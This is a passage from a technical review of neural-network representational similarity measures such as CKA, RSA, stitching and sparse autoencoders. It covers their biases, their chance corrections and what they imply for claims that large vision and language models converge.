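Researchers could make a network's CKA map resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot while keeping accuracy above 85%. In another test, they retrained wide ResNets to have nearly the same map as a narrow one, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. This casts doubt on conclusions about wide networks drawn from the typical pattern in their CKA maps.

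Davari and colleagues examined the last hidden layer of the network with high similarity between all layers and found that retraining had moved a group of images from a single class away from the rest. The objective did not require this, but their formula describes this kind of change.

These experiments show that networks that perform well can have different CKA scores. The experimenters optimized for these distortions, so the results don't show that ordinary training produces them. The maps also compare layers within one network, not separate training runs. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter the problematic changes. They advise particular caution when comparing networks that were trained differently or in unknown ways, such as models downloaded from the internet.

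### Whether the scores track behaviour

A useful score should change when a network is altered in ways that affect what it can do, and not otherwise. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA against this standard in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*.

In one test of CKA, researchers deleted principal directions from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those of least variance. After each deletion, they compared the reduced layer with the original. They counted a change as detectable once CKA showed a larger difference than it did between two BERT models trained from different seeds. They also trained a linear readout to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. On the full layer, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

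PWCCA detected the change after about 55% of the directions were gone, when the readout's accuracy was 75%. Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%, and CKA only at 97%, when accuracy had fallen to 63%. But PWCCA was too sensitive to differences between seeds. It measured a greater distance between layer 7 in two models trained from different seeds than between layer 7 and any other layer within one model.

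Ding and colleagues then built larger tests from over 30,000 comparisons. For each test, they used the representation that performed best on some task as the reference. They measured how dissimilar every other representation was to the reference and how much worse it performed. They reported the rank correlation between these two measurements, which is 1 if more dissimilar representations always perform worse and 0 if there is no relation.

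| What differs between the representations | Performance measured | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Readout of sentiment | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| BERT: seed and number of deleted directions | Readout of sentiment | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| BERT: seed of the final training stage | Sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| BERT: seeds of both training stages | Sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
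| BERT: seeds of both training stages | Sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| ResNet: seed and layer | Readout of 100 image classes | 0.51 | 0.49 | – |
| ResNet: seed | Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images | 0.04 | 0.06 | – |

CKA did best at comparing different layers, the use for which Kornblith and colleagues had recommended it. It did much worse at comparing the same layer across separate runs, which is the comparison that matters for convergence. Across 100 ResNets that differed only in their seed, CKA was almost no help in predicting how well the networks would handle corrupted images. The other scores did no better. Ding and colleagues suggest that the scores may have done poorly because performance varied less in these tests than in the word-overlap test, where accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

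The results of the word-overlap test are more encouraging. All 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT and did about equally well on ordinary sentences. Ding and colleagues computed the three similarity scores from ordinary sentences, but all three still correlated moderately with performance on the unusual ones. CKA's correlation was the weakest, and for most layers the difference from the others was statistically significant. This means that CKA misses some differences between runs that affect behaviour.

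No score in these tests could have reached a correlation of 1, because a representation can change in many ways that don't affect one particular task. The tests also compare levels of accuracy, so two networks that make the same number of errors on entirely different inputs count as the same. In a later survey, Klabunde and colleagues note that few studies relate representational to functional similarity, and report tests in which no measure consistently did better than the others.

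### How the choice of inputs changes the score

In the example with a score of 0.97, the shared direction accounts for half the variance only because the easy feature varies across the inputs. Suppose the easy feature is whether a photograph shows an animal, and the test set contains only photographs of animals. If the private directions do not depend on that feature, CKA drops to 0, although neither network has changed.

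The choice of inputs can also hide a difference. The two small XOR networks, A and B, have a CKA of 0.2 when it is computed over all four inputs. If the test set contains only 00 and 01, CKA is 1, because each hidden layer then produces just two patterns, one for each input.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tests whether pairs of vision models that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on another. This depended heavily on the models' training objective and less on their architecture and size. The result held for linear CKA, CKA with a narrow RBF kernel and RSA. With the narrow kernel, which compares only close neighbours, similarities between models trained on labelled images were more consistent across datasets than those between models trained to match images with text.

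A ranking of model pairs by CKA on one set of images may not hold on another. Evidence that large models converge is stronger if it comes from several kinds of input, especially if the models had different training objectives.

### The defence of CKA, and how much agreement between scores adds

The directions that dominate CKA reflect real structure in the networks. When Kornblith and colleagues used linear CKA to match corresponding layers in separately trained convolutional networks, it was almost always right, which would be hard to explain if the networks had no strong directions in common. High-variance directions are also the easiest for a later layer to use, because it can read them with small weights and noise disturbs them less. In BERT's last layer, CKA first detected a change when 3% of the directions remained, about 23 of 768. Those directions preserved 13 of the 30 percentage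 points by which the readout had beaten chance.

There is also some causal evidence. Lampinen and colleagues showed through interventions that a network uses its dominant direction, but they did not test whether another run used a matching direction in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* comes closer by moving word directions from one model to another, though it chose those directions for their effect on the output rather than their variance. It is therefore well supported that separate networks share their dominant directions, but whether they use them in the same way has been tested less.

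Researchers often say their results don't depend on CKA because another score gives similar results. For example, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* compares models with human brain activity using RSA and reports consistent results with CKA. How much this check adds depends on whether the two scores could have disagreed.

CKA and RSA have little room to disagree. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that they become largely the same once RSA includes a centering step. The squared distance between the patterns for inputs i and j is

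Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

where K is the table of dot products. The first term is the same along each row of the table and the second is the same down each column, so centering removes both. What remains is −2 times the centered K, and the factor −2 cancels when one takes the cosine between two networks' tables. RSA with squared distances, centering and a cosine is therefore exactly linear CKA.

The brain study used correlation distance, which is half the squared distance between patterns centered across units and scaled to length 1. Its check with CKA could therefore have shown whether the results depended on this scaling or on the method of comparing tables. But the check is not an independent measurement, because both scores weight directions by variance and share any weakness that comes from doing so.

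Centering can still make a large difference. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) gives an example with three inputs and two units in which linear CKA is 0 but RSA without centering is about a third. The uncentered score can never be lower than that for three points in a plane, so it makes unrelated networks look somewhat alike.

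The same issue affects Qian and Pehlevan's claim that irrelevant noise drives RSA towards 0 in proportion to 1/P. The claim holds for RSA with centering, and for the common version that correlates the tables, but not for the version they define, which is the cosine between uncentered tables of squared distances. Strong noise makes all the entries in the second table nearly equal, and the cosine is then the mean of the first table's entries divided by their root mean square. This ratio doesn't shrink as inputs are added. For ten independent, normally distributed signals of equal strength, it is about 0.91, whereas CKA on 10,000 inputs would be about 0.03.

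Other scores are related more loosely. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) describe two families of measures. Some, such as CCA and Procrustes distance, fit an explicit map between the units of two networks, while others, such as RSA and CKA, compare tables of similarities. The families overlap, since Procrustes distance is equivalent to a score computed from the tables. In the 2024 paper on decodable information, Harvey and colleagues show that CCA, like CKA, measures the average agreement between readouts, but CKA penalizes large readout weights while CCA penalizes large outputs. They also prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts on average, but that the converse can fail when the networks differ in many small directions.

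Two scores can share a mathematical form and still disagree. In the example with one shared direction, CKA was 0.97 and the mean squared canonical correlation was 0.02. High values for both would have been evidence that the networks also share their weaker directions. Agreement between CKA and centered RSA would have added almost no evidence.

### Which claims a CKA score supports

A high CKA score on a stated set of inputs supports the claim that two networks have similar dominant directions of activity on those inputs. It supports a claim about a weaker feature only if the score is extremely close to 1. Suppose a principal direction in one network holds a share q of the variance, and the other network has no activity correlated with it. CKA can then be no higher than

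√( 1 − q² / Σλᵢ² )

where the λᵢ are the first network's shares of variance along all its principal directions. In the example, Σλᵢ² is 0.257, so a score has to exceed 0.995 before it rules out that the second network lacks any trace of the 5% direction. For a 1% direction, the threshold is 0.9998. This is how a CKA close enough to 1 can guarantee that two clouds of activity nearly coincide, while 0.97 leaves room for half the variance to differ. Researchers can calculate the threshold from one network's variances before they claim that a feature is shared.

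Two models that both score high against a third model, or a brain, may still have much less in common with each other. XOR networks A and B each have a CKA of 0.63 with the layer that copies the two input bits, but only 0.2 with each other. This means 1 − CKA isn't a true distance, because its value for A and B (0.8) is larger than the sum of their values with the copying layer (0.37 + 0.37).

A low CKA score shows that the layers' dominant directions differ on the inputs tested. Claiming that the networks represent different information requires two more checks. One is to fit linear maps from each layer to the other, which would expose a copy hidden under noise. The other is to recompute the score without a few of the inputs, to see whether they are responsible for the low value. Even if no linear map connects the layers, the networks may follow the same general procedure, like the networks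 that all add numbers by representing them on circles but use different frequencies.

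## Whether convergence survives correction for chance

Two layers with unrelated activity can have a CKA of 0.5 or more if researchers compare them on too few inputs. Wide layers inflate the score most, and larger models usually have wider layers, so chance alone could make models look more alike as they grow. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measured this effect and recalculated Huh and colleagues' evidence that vision and language models converge.

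### Why unrelated networks score above zero

Linear CKA adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. Suppose all units have variance 1, units within a network are uncorrelated, and the two networks are unrelated. The true covariance between any two units from different networks is then zero, but the covariance measured on n inputs misses zero by a random amount, typically about 1/√(n−1). Squaring makes every miss positive, so the misses add up instead of cancelling. Each pair of units contributes 1/(n−1) on average, and layers of widths d_x and d_y have d_x·d_y pairs, so

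expected sum of squared covariances = d_x·d_y / (n − 1)

CKA divides this sum by the matching totals within each network. For two unrelated layers of equal width d with normally distributed activity, the score is about d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, such layers score about 0.43 at a width of 768, 0.5 at 1,024 and 0.8 at 4,096.

These figures assume the variance is spread evenly over all directions. If it isn't, the participation ratio D, the effective number of directions, replaces d. A layer with 4,096 units but a D of 10 has a chance level of only about 0.01, so a model's width alone doesn't determine how much its scores are inflated.

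The effect persists when two networks really are similar. If their true CKA is 0.25 and their variance is spread evenly as before, their measured CKA on 1,024 inputs would be about 0.63 at a width of 1,024 and about 0.85 at a width of 4,096. Gröger and colleagues prove that in this setting, measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed, however low the true value.

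Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower chance level. If two lists of k neighbours are unrelated, each input on one list has a k/(n−1) chance of being on the other, so the expected score is also k/(n−1). For lists of ten among 1,024 inputs, this gives the chance score of about 0.01 mentioned earlier. The chance level doesn't depend on width, and researchers can use the same k for every model.

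### Removing the bias from the score itself

The diagonal of a similarity table compares each input with itself. These entries are large in any network, so they make two tables look alike even when the networks have nothing in common. *Debiased CKA* sets the diagonals to zero and uses an estimator of HSIC given in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (2007):

HSIC = [ tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1) / ((n−1)(n−2)) − 2·1ᵀKL1 / (n−2) ] / ( n(n−3) )

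Here K and L are the tables with zero diagonals, and the last two terms replace centering. For unrelated networks, this estimate averages exactly zero at any width. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* applies debiased CKA to brain scans, where the average number of measurement points ranges from 112 in one region to 997 in another. Without the correction, the larger regions could score higher just because they have more points.

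Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Centered Kernel Distance* that recording only some of a system's units causes a different error. The denominator of CKA compares each system with itself, including pairing every recorded unit with itself. If the sample of units is small, these self-pairs make up too large a share of the pairs, which inflates the denominator and lowers the score. This matters for brains, where experimenters record a small fraction of the neurons, but usually not for artificial networks, where they can record every unit. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) offers an HSIC estimator that leaves out repeated inputs and repeated units. However, CKA is a ratio of such estimates, and Xiong and colleagues show that it has no unbiased estimator.

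They instead analyse the *centered kernel distance* (CKD), which uses the same ingredients without the division:

CKD² = ⟨K̃, K̃⟩ + ⟨L̃, L̃⟩ − 2⟨K̃, L̃⟩

Here K̃ and L̃ are the centered tables, each divided by its number of units, and ⟨K̃, L̃⟩ is the average product of matching entries. Each term has an unbiased estimator, so CKD² does too. For M inputs and samples of N_X and N_Y units, the variance of the estimate is at most proportional to CKD²·ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y. Recording 20 neurons in each of two brains for 1,000 images gives an ε of about 0.10, while recording 100 neurons in each for 100 images gives 0.03 with half as many measurements. The complexity of the images doesn't affect this rate.

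Unlike CKA, CKD depends on the overall scale of the activity and has no fixed maximum. Xiong and colleagues do not claim it is a better measure. Both corrections also apply to one pair of layers at a time, whereas Huh and colleagues searched many pairs.

### Choosing the best of many layer pairs

A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers. Even if all the layers are unrelated, the highest of the 768 scores will be well above their average. For independent, normally distributed scores, the expected gap is about 3.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.6 for two models with 12 layers each. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real gap is smaller, but it still tends to grow with depth.

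Searching for the best-matching pair of layers has little effect on mutual nearest-neighbour scores. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation of the chance score is about 0.001, assuming that overlaps for different inputs are independent. The best of 768 unrelated pairs would score about 0.013, far below the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported. For CKA, the search compounds the inflation from chance similarity, because it tends to select the layers with the highest chance levels.

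### The permutation correction

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by shuffling the data. For one vision layer and one language layer, they compute the ordinary score on matching images and captions. They then shuffle the captions and compute the score again. Shuffling changes which caption goes with which image but leaves each network's activity otherwise unchanged. They repeat the shuffling and scoring between 200 and 500 times.

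Next, they sort the shuffled scores together with the real score s and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th of 501 scores. The corrected score is

max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

The correction sets any score at or below the threshold to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. The method also computes a p-value by counting the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, adding 1 and dividing by K + 1, where K is the number of shuffles. If the networks are unrelated, the corrected score is above zero at most 5% of the time.

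When a study reports the highest score among many layer pairs, each shuffle has to apply to all layers at once. Gröger and colleagues recompute the whole grid of scores after each shuffle, keep the highest, and set the threshold from these maxima. They found that correcting each pair separately and then taking the highest result isn't enough, because in simulated models made of pure noise, that maximum still rose as they added layers.

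In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the thresholds are just above 0.5 for layers with 1,024 units and 0.8 for layers with 4,096, so the correction brings the inflated scores of 0.63 and 0.85 back to about 0.25. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, corrected CKA closely matched debiased CKA. The guarantee requires the inputs to be interchangeable. If they come in related groups, such as frames from the same video, the shuffling has to preserve the groups.

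### What the correction did to the Platonic evidence

Gröger and colleagues applied this to the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, with 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the similarity between a vision model and a language model correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
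| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes, as a similarity (DINOv2 vision models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKA limited to shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

After the correction, the neighbour measures kept their trend, and the others lost much or all of it. Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks come to agree on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall geometry. They found the same pattern between language models and video models, although small video models agreed less with language models of any size. Herbst and colleagues also found that the neighbour trend for newer language models remains after the correction.

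All 204 model pairs were significantly more similar than chance by the global measures too, so their overall geometry is related. This similarity no longer clearly increased with capability, although the correlation for linear CKA was still 0.45. Huh and colleagues hadn't relied on the trend that the correction removed, since they had called the trend in CKA very weak. A very weak trend can still have a correlation as high as 0.86, because correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how steeply.

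Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that convergence of the overall geometry remains an open question because correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend. For example, suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.62 and a chance level of 0.5, while another has a CKA of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.05. Corrected separately, they score 0.24 and 0.37. But the maximum is 0.62 and its threshold is about 0.5, so the corrected maximum is 0.24, and the second pair's stronger relationship is lost. The figures for debiased CKA give some support to this objection, because debiasing had already removed most of the width effect, so width can't explain much of the fall from 0.65 to −0.01.

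Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the models place neighbours at similar distances, using CKA with RBF kernels of several widths. With the narrowest kernel, raw scores were near 1, but corrected scores were about zero and most model pairs scored no higher than chance to a significant degree. With wider kernels, significant similarity remained, but it levelled off as the language models improved. They conclude that models share neighbours but not local distances.

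However, the narrow kernel is a weak test of this. Two inputs that are five bandwidths apart have a similarity of e^(−12.5), or about four in a million. If most inputs are at least that far apart, nearly all the entries off the table's diagonal are close to zero, and CKA can't detect agreement about distances even if it exists.

### Whether relations or distances converge

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) replies that comparing CKA with mutual nearest neighbours mixes two questions. CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on how similar they are, while mutual nearest neighbours covers only close pairs and ignores the distances. The paper separates the questions with four measures, which cover relations and distances, each at a local and a global scale.

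Their measure of local relations is mutual nearest neighbours. For global relations, they use the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. To build it, one goes through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and links each pair that is not already connected through other inputs. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. If the networks are unrelated, the expected score is 2/n, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

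After the permutation correction, all 204 model pairs had significant agreement on both measures of relations, and agreement generally increased with model size. You et al. conclude that relations converge globally as well as locally.

The term "global" overstates what the measure captures. The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The measure therefore depends heavily on local structure, which may be why it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with mutual nearest neighbours across the model pairs. You et al. acknowledge that individual links need not span long distances, but argue that together they connect the entire set.

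For the distance measures, they kept the shared neighbours and links but weighted each by how similar its length was in the two networks. A link whose lengths are a and b, after adjusting for each network's overall scale, gets the weight exp(−|log a − log b| / τ), so a smaller τ penalises differences in length more heavily. This τ is unrelated to the threshold in the permutation correction. The table shows how much of the average corrected score remained and how many of the 204 model pairs were still significant.

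| τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept | Significant pairs, neighbours | Significant pairs, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 100% | 100% | 204 | 204 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 204 | 201 |
| 0.0001 | Almost 0 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 183 | 82 |

The scores have to fall as τ shrinks, because each mismatch is penalised more. You et al. therefore also tested whether larger models still agreed more than smaller ones. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and neighbour agreement fell from 0.91 without weighting to 0.38 at τ = 0.1 and 0.29 at τ = 0.0001. For the tree, it fell from 0.77 to 0.39 and then 0.13. The trend with vision model size was more robust. At τ = 0.1, the correlation was still 0.71 for neighbours and 0.72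 for the tree, compared with 0.76 and 0.89 without weighting.

So distances converge much less than relations, but the evidence doesn't rule out some convergence in distances. A τ of 0.01 heavily penalizes even a 2% difference, which is a strict standard for two networks trained on different kinds of data. The pattern was similar when the researchers measured agreement by cosine similarity, estimated distances along a curved surface, or compared video models with language models.

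### What the surviving agreement could consist of

The permutation correction tests the hypothesis that two networks have no relationship. Rejecting it doesn't show which features the networks share, and a few broad shared features may be enough to reject it.

Suppose the 1,024 images and captions fall into 16 equal groups, defined by four yes-or-no features such as whether the subject is an animal. Both networks keep the groups apart but arrange the members of each group in unrelated ways. An item's ten nearest neighbours then all come from the 63 other members of its group, so the expected score is 10/63, or 0.16. This matches the highest score that Huh and colleagues found between vision and language models. With three shared features, the expected score would be 10/127, or 0.08, so scores could rise with language model quality just because better models separate items by one more broad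 feature. With four shared features, the spanning trees would have about 3% of their links in common, roughly 16 times the chance level. The permutation test would find significant agreement in both cases, although the networks share only three or four features.

Like CKA, neighbour scores give more weight to high-variance features. A feature that holds 5% of the variance, as parity did in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, accounts for only 5% of the average squared distance between inputs, so it often has little influence on which inputs are neighbours.

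Some results suggest that much of the agreement is about broad distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of image–caption pairs from 1,024 to a million while keeping the number of neighbours fixed, and the trend with language-model capability became much weaker. With a million pairs, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog may all be dogs, so models have to agree on finer details to choose the same ten. In the example with 16 groups, the expected score would fall to about 0.0002. Herbst and colleagues also found that agreement between vision and language models survives a large reduction in the number of dimensions, as expected if a few strong features produce it. However, neither result identifies those features, and the larger dataset may also contain more uninformative captions.

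Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues report overall scores, not results for individual features. Mahner and colleagues come closest to a feature-by-feature test, with a chance-corrected comparison of dimensions in vision models. The kinds of objects that dominated the shared dimensions fit the idea of broad categories. But they didn't compare vision models with language models, or rank the dimensions by how hard they are to compute. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) proposes comparing models concept by concept, using sparse autoencoders, which break activity down into many features, only a few of them active at once. The framework assumes that the models' representations come from a common set of concepts, which is part of what a test of convergence needs to establish. It is unclear whether anyone has tested the agreement between vision and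 language models using features whose computational difficulty is known.

Researchers could address part of the question by labeling the broad features of each image and running a permutation test that shuffles captions only among images with the same labels. The shuffled data would keep any agreement due to those features, so a real score above the new threshold would have to come from something else. In the example with 16 groups, the corrected score would drop from about 0.15 to roughly zero.

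## Tests that go beyond an overall similarity score

Even when corrected for chance, a similarity score is a single number for a whole layer, and a few broad features may account for it. Other methods come closer to showing what two networks share. Some test whether one network can use another's activity, and others compare the networks feature by feature.

### How model stitching works

*Model stitching*, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver. Here f(x) is the sender's activity on input x at the join, and g(x) is the activity that the receiver's own early layers would produce there. A small *connector* T maps f(x) to T(f(x)), which the receiver's late layers take as input. Researchers freeze both networks and train only T.

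The connector is normally an affine map, since a more flexible one could learn to solve the task by itself. In image networks, it applies the same weights and shifts at every position. If both layers have 64 units per position, the connector has 64 × 64 weights and 64 shifts, or 4,160 adjustable numbers.

There are two main ways to train T. *Task training* adjusts T until the stitched network gives as many correct answers as possible. *Direct matching* uses ordinary linear regression to make T(f(x)) as close as possible to g(x), without regard to the answers.

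Two 2021 studies, by Bansal et al. and Csiszárik et al., used stitching to compare networks that had learned the same task under different settings. The stitched networks lost very little accuracy, which suggested that successful networks have functionally similar representations. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, which CKA is based on, to bound the error after stitching. Such a bound implies that well-aligned networks stitch well, but not that networks that stitch well are aligned.

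### Stitching networks that have little in common

Bansal and colleagues had joined only layers at the same depth. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined every block of one small ResNet to every block of another, for all 256 ordered pairs of 16 designs. Accuracy was high whenever the sender's layer came at the same relative depth as the receiver's or later, even if the two were far apart. They had expected each layer to stitch well with only one or two others. Stitching untrained networks mostly gave low accuracy, so the connector alone doesn't explain the high accuracy of the trained ones.

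The harmless explanation is that a late layer still contains the class of the image, and the connector only has to pass it on. The other is that the connector produces unnatural patterns that happen to trigger the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues favoured the second explanation, but their test, which measured how far the connector's output was from the expected activity, was inconclusive.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) provided better evidence for it in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNets and ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of whether a layer scores as most similar to the layer at the same depth in another run. They added an easier test of whether a layer scores as most similar to itself. The table gives the percentage of layers each method identified correctly.

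| Method | ResNet, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet, other run | Transformer, other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task training | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Error of the direct match | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

When the connector was trained on the task, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Near-ties may explain part of this, because most pairs of layers scored close to the maximum, so tiny differences decided the ranking. But Balogh and Jelasity also trained a detector for each layer to recognize activity unlike the layer's normal activity. For most pairs of layers, the detector could distinguish the task-trained connector's output from normal activity almost perfectly. This was true even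 for some layers stitched to themselves, where the connector copied the layer's activity perfectly until training changed it. With direct matching, similarity scores were high only when the connector's output looked normal.

Balogh and Jelasity still recommend task training for negative results. If even a connector that is free to exploit any weakness can't make the receiver work, the representations are incompatible.

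In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together classifiers with very different biases, then networks trained on different tasks and different kinds of data. Finally, they replaced the sender with clustered random noise. Stitching succeeded in every case, with receivers trained on MNIST or ImageNet. The noise result is easy to understand if each cluster stands for one class. An affine map can generally send ten cluster centres in a space of nine or more dimensions to any ten points, including ten that the receiver classifies correctly. So successful stitching can mean only that the sender separates the classes.

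### Stitching with inputs that one network cannot tell apart

A network that recognizes cats by their shape and one that recognizes them by a coloured pixel both separate cats from dogs, but they ignore different changes to the image. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) propose a similarity test that accounts for this difference.

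For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activity in the sender at the join as the image does, even if the two look different to a person. They then train the connector on these synthetic inputs, using the receiver's own responses to them as targets, and test the stitched network on ordinary images. If changes that barely affect the sender also barely affect the receiver, the receiver's responses to the synthetic inputs will be close to its responses to the original images, and the connector will learn the right map. Otherwise, the targets will be wrong and the stitched network's outputs will differ from the receiver's.

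Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into one ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The first was the same network, the second came from a different seed, the third had a different kind of pretraining, and the fourth had learned to rely on a pixel whose colour revealed the class. Ordinary stitching gave high similarity scores in the deep layers for all four. With the synthetic inputs, agreement fell more sharply for each successive sender, and for the pixel network it soon dropped to chance. The difference between the first two matters most here because it means that changing only the seed changed what the network ignores.

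The synthetic inputs also mostly fixed a related problem. When the experimenters added coloured pixels that neither network had seen in training, an ordinary connector learned to use them, so some of the apparent similarity came from the connector.

This fix depends on the connector's training targets. If the connector learns from the true labels, the receiver's own responses to the synthetic inputs play no part, and the pixel network looks similar again. Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that nobody has an independent standard of functional similarity to check such methods against. The synthetic inputs needn't look like photographs, so two networks could respond differently to them and still respond the same way to all real photographs.

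### Transferring a variable between networks

Stitching replaces everything the receiver has computed up to the join. A more selective test replaces one part of the activity and leaves the rest alone. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, does this by learning a rotation for each network, with a scaling factor, that gathers the activity for some variable into the first few coordinates. Call the rotations Q₁ and Q₂, and let D be the matrix that keeps those coordinates and sets the others to zero. The experimenter runs network 1 on one input and network 2 on another, which gives activity h₁ and h₂, and then replaces h₂ with

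h₂′ = Q₂⁻¹ [ (I − D) Q₂h₂ + D Q₁h₁ ]

Network 2 now has its own activity except for the chosen variable, whose value comes from network 1. The test checks whether network 2 produces the output that matches the new value. Suppose both networks count objects and then emit one token per object. If network 1 received seven objects and network 2 received three, network 2 should emit seven tokens after the transfer.

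Grant trains the rotations on transfers in both directions between the networks and within each network, then reports the accuracy of the worst direction on new cases. The transfers within a network discourage the rotations from using activity that doesn't affect behaviour. Success is therefore good evidence that both networks represent the variable at that layer, in forms that differ only by rotation and scale, and that both can use it.

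In Grant's counting task, the transfer worked well between recurrent networks from different seeds but badly between a recurrent network and a transformer, even though their hidden activity scored fairly high on CKA and RSA. The transfer between the two architectures was poor because, as earlier work showed, the recurrent network carries the count forward from step to step, while the transformer recomputes it from the whole sequence each time. Recurrent networks trained on different counting tasks each had a usable number variable, but it didn't transfer fully between them.

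In the same networks, ordinary stitching worked almost perfectly with a connector of rank 2, whereas the transfer needed about four dimensions. Stitching needs only one workable pattern for each output, but a transferred variable also has to work alongside whatever else the receiving network represents.

These experiments used small networks and few seeds. Grant also compared copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, some trained to produce toxic text and others harmless text. Transfers between two toxic copies worked better than transfers between a toxic copy and a harmless one. But all the copies came from one pretrained model, so the result provides little evidence about independently trained networks.

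The larger problem is that researchers have to name the variable first. The rotations are trained on the output that would follow if the variable changed, and researchers can't work that out for a variable they haven't thought of. Grant also tests a version without a named variable, which transfers everything relevant to behaviour at once. But that version only requires the receiving network to behave as the sender would, so it can't distinguish one intermediate step from another. The method also doesn't guarantee that the transplanted coordinates exclude irrelevant activity.

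### Sparse autoencoders and their own variability

*Sparse autoencoders* are the usual way to look for features without naming them in advance. An autoencoder of this kind is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity h from a long list of numbers z, only a few of which may be above zero at once:

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The function σ removes the negative and weak entries. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in the layer. Researchers try to name a feature by looking at the texts or images that activate it.

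One way to compare two networks is to train an autoencoder on each and count the features the autoencoders have in common, but this count can also depend on the autoencoders' random seeds. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that changing only the seed can lead to substantially different features, even when the autoencoders are trained on the same network.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for individual features. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, using the same text in the same order. A feature counted as reappearing in another autoencoder if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature there. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of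 the others, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With ten times as much training, about 8% were still unstable.

The rate depends on the type of autoencoder. One that used a penalty to limit feature activity, instead of fixing the number of active features, had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the network's activity less accurately. In a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features were stable, although some still looked easy to interpret.

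Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But the unstable features weren't random. Their directions were concentrated in a region with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, compared with 80% for the stable features, and the region from one seed closely fitted the unstable features from another. A region that large would capture about 60% of any set of directions by chance, so the more informative result is that it fitted unstable features from another seed almost as well as those from its own.

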